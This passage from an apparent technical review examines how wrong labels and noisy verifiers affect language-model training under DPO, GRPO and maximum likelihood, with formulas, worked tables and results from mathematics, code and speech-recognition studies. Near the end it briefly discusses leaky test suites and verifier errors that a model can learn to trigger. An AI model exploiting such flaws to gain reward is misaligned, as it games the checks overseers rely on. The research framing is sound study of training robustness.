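Pairing whole right solutions with whole wrong ones brought no improvement over the fine-tuned student. A wrong solution usually contains many valid steps, and this loss penalizes those too. To find the harmful step, the researchers took eight wrong solutions to each problem, had the student continue from each step several times, and cut each solution off at the step that left the lowest chance of success. With these shorter negative examples, the student did as well as if it had trained on eight times as much of the original data.

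Setlur and colleagues ruled out plain fine-tuning on wrong solutions because they expected it to teach more errors. Yu and colleagues later found that it improved student models in mathematics almost as much as fine-tuning on right solutions did. This result is consistent with the benefit of training on contrasting pairs, because plain fine-tuning on a nearly correct solution mostly teaches the valid steps, while the shortened pairs teach the student where solutions go wrong.

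Contrast can also make a labelling error more harmful. If a pair is reversed, DPO raises the probability of the wrong answer and lowers that of the right one. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) reports that DPO's results got markedly worse as the share of reversed pairs rose from 0% to 40%.

### How wrong labels become wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, the student never copies a wrong label directly. The label does its harm by making the verifier reward the wrong answers. Let ρ⁺ be the verifier's false-positive rate (wrong answers accepted) and ρ⁻ its false-negative rate (right answers rejected). With rewards of 1 and 0, right answers earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong ones earn ρ⁺. The difference is

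J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

The baseline removes whatever reward the two kinds of answer have in common, so noise multiplies the average learning signal by J. Suppose the student gets a question right 30% of the time:

| | Perfect verifier | Accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong | Accepts 30% of right answers, 50% of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Average reward, used as baseline | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
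| Average weight of a right answer | +0.70 | +0.49 | −0.14 |
| Average weight of a wrong answer | −0.30 | −0.21 | +0.06 |

With the second verifier, the student still learns in the right direction, but at 70% of the strength. With the third, training makes right answers less likely.

Repeated fine-tuning on accepted samples has the same turning point. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by (1 − ρ⁻)/ρ⁺, which is above 1 exactly when J is positive. If the student starts at 30% accuracy and reproduces the accepted answers in their proportions, its accuracy rises to 66% after one round and 90% after two with the second verifier, but falls to 20% and then 13% with the third. So random verifier errors don't have to limit final accuracy, even without negative examples, as long as the student keeps producing new answers.

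Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how this plays out under GRPO. If p is now the student's probability of a wrong answer and s is the standard deviation of the rewards, p changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/s) · p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, p eventually falls to 0. At J = 0.5, this takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. If J is negative, p rises to 1. A student that never answers correctly stays at p = 1 even if J is positive, because it has no right answers to reinforce.

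Experiments on Python tasks confirmed the change of direction at J = 0. But training budgets are limited, so a slower start can mean a worse result. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 without noise. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. They add that a penalty for moving far from the original model, which many developers use, can make the drop in performance permanent.

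False positives can do more harm than false negatives at the same J because they also increase s. Suppose the student is right 20% of the time. Without noise, J/s is 2.5. A false-negative rate of 10% lowers it to 2.34, while a false-positive rate of 10% lowers it to 2.0, because wrong answers are four times as common as right ones and the verifier therefore misjudges more of them. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found that false positives did more harm in mathematics. GRPO's average score fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false negatives and to 46.8 with 10% false positives.

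By the formula above, and contrary to Hou's argument, dividing by the standard deviation does not cancel the effect of J when the verifier flips its verdicts at random, because the flips widen the spread of the rewards. For a student that is right 30% of the time, flipping 10% of verdicts cuts J/s to 77% of its clean value. In Hou's experiment, though, the damage from flipping 10% of verdicts was too small to measure. The model reached 44.4% with clean rewards, and 42.1% and 45.9% in two runs with flipped verdicts. Hou notes that the optimiser rescales weak gradients, which may explain part of this tolerance. With 30% flipped, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain on a separate validation set.

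### Random flips and the model's own mistakes

A wrong reference answer is a special case. If a question has one right answer and the verifier compares answers exactly, it rejects every right answer when the reference is wrong. Then ρ⁻ = 1 and J = −ρ⁺, where ρ⁺ is the share of the student's wrong answers that match the reference. The harm should therefore depend on how often the student gives that wrong answer.

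The best-known evidence that training can tolerate errors comes from randomly reversed rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed every reward on a random 40% of them. J was −1 on those problems and +1 on the others, an average of 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. One likely reason is that the unreversed rewards all reinforce sound mathematics, while the reversed ones reinforce many mistakes that have little in common. Training failed when rewards were reversed on 50% of the problems, which made the average J zero.

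This tolerance may not extend to other models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although the average J was still 0.4. The Qwen models also improve on MATH-500 with rewards that contain almost no information. Lv and colleagues reached 70.2% by rewarding stock reasoning phrases without checking any answers, and *Spurious Rewards* reports gains of 15 to 20 points or more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from random or incorrect rewards. Some of this improvement may come from memorized problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A high MATH-500 score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from noisy rewards.

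Labels taken from a model's own mistakes make training less effective, and more of them do more harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the labels that *Spurious Rewards* had used as incorrect and excluded 16.4% of them, mostly because the answers were correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the incorrect labels. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were.

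During training, the model earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong labels as from the right ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. When every label was wrong, it was about as accurate as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it also solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Scattered errors were at least as harmful in this study. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, accuracy fell between 6.7% and 27.8% below the untrained model's. The formula would predict little change, because the student's answers seldom match a random label and J is close to zero. GRPO's normalisation may be partly responsible. It gives a single chance match among 16 answers a weight of +3.87, so a few coincidences can dominate the training.

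Human labelling errors also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

If the error rates are known, a builder can replace each reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/J, which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated the rates for real reward models, and correcting for random flips raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points. A related correction brought no consistent benefit in Zhu and Kang's tests with 50% wrong labels, even though they gave it the true noise rate. Such a correction adjusts rewards in the same way for every question, but mislabelled questions need their rewards reversed.

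Some consistent errors don't get worse during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied tests that accept some wrong programs but have a positive J overall. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow in any of three model families. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors a model can learn to trigger, sometimes even those that are rare at first, are worse than random errors.

### Compared with maximum likelihood

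The clearest like-for-like comparison comes from speech recognition. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, had teacher models transcribe about 54 hours of banking calls. They trained one student to reproduce the transcripts by maximum likelihood. Another wrote its own transcripts and trained with GRPO, with a higher reward the closer it came to the teacher's version. The table gives word error rates, so lower is better:

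| Source of the labels | Errors in the labels | Maximum likelihood | GRPO | Maximum likelihood, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4% | 32.1% | 14.1% | 22.8% |
| Whisper Small | 17.2% | 20.2% | 12.7% | 17.4% |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6% | 17.2% | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Correct transcripts | none | 10.3% | 10.8% | 9.5% |

GRPO did slightly worse than maximum likelihood with correct transcripts and far better with faulty ones, so its advantage here comes from tolerating errors. If a label contains a wrong word that none of the student's samples contain, every sample loses the same amount of reward and the baseline cancels it. The student trained with maximum likelihood copied nearly all of the teacher's wrong words. The student trained with GRPO copied 68% of them when the transcript had one error, but only 27% when it had eleven or more.

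The order of training also matters. Before any training on these labels, the teacher's wrong words appeared in 10% to 30% of the student's samples. After maximum-likelihood training they appeared in more than 95%, so GRPO had little to compare. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found a much better recovery on GSM8K, where corrupted fine-tuning data lowered scores by up to 43.57 points before GRPO and by at most 1.83 after it. That experiment corrupted only the fine-tuning examples, whereas Kumar and colleagues also based the rewards on the faulty labels.

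Speech recognition is a favourable case for GRPO. If a transcript has one wrong word, GRPO can still use the other words to rank the student's attempts, whereas a wrong final answer to a mathematics problem gives no partial credit. The student also has to make different mistakes from its teacher, and language models often make the same ones. It must also be able to produce the right answer. For Hindi and three other languages, the English-trained student could not write the required text, so it needed maximum-likelihood training first.

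In mathematics, maximum likelihood may tolerate some errors better than GRPO does. Yu and colleagues' student models lost only about 2% of their accuracy when trained on wrong solutions instead of right ones, while Zhu and Kang's GRPO-trained model lost 9.8 points when all its labels were wrong. This is plausibly because maximum likelihood copies the whole solution, including its many valid steps. GRPO reinforces what separates accepted answers from rejected ones, which is the mistake when the label is wrong.

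These experiments used different models and training data, so comparing their results can't show which method tolerates wrong answers better. Chaudhry's design could show this because it gives both methods the same student, questions and verifier, but Chaudhry ran it only with correct reference answers.
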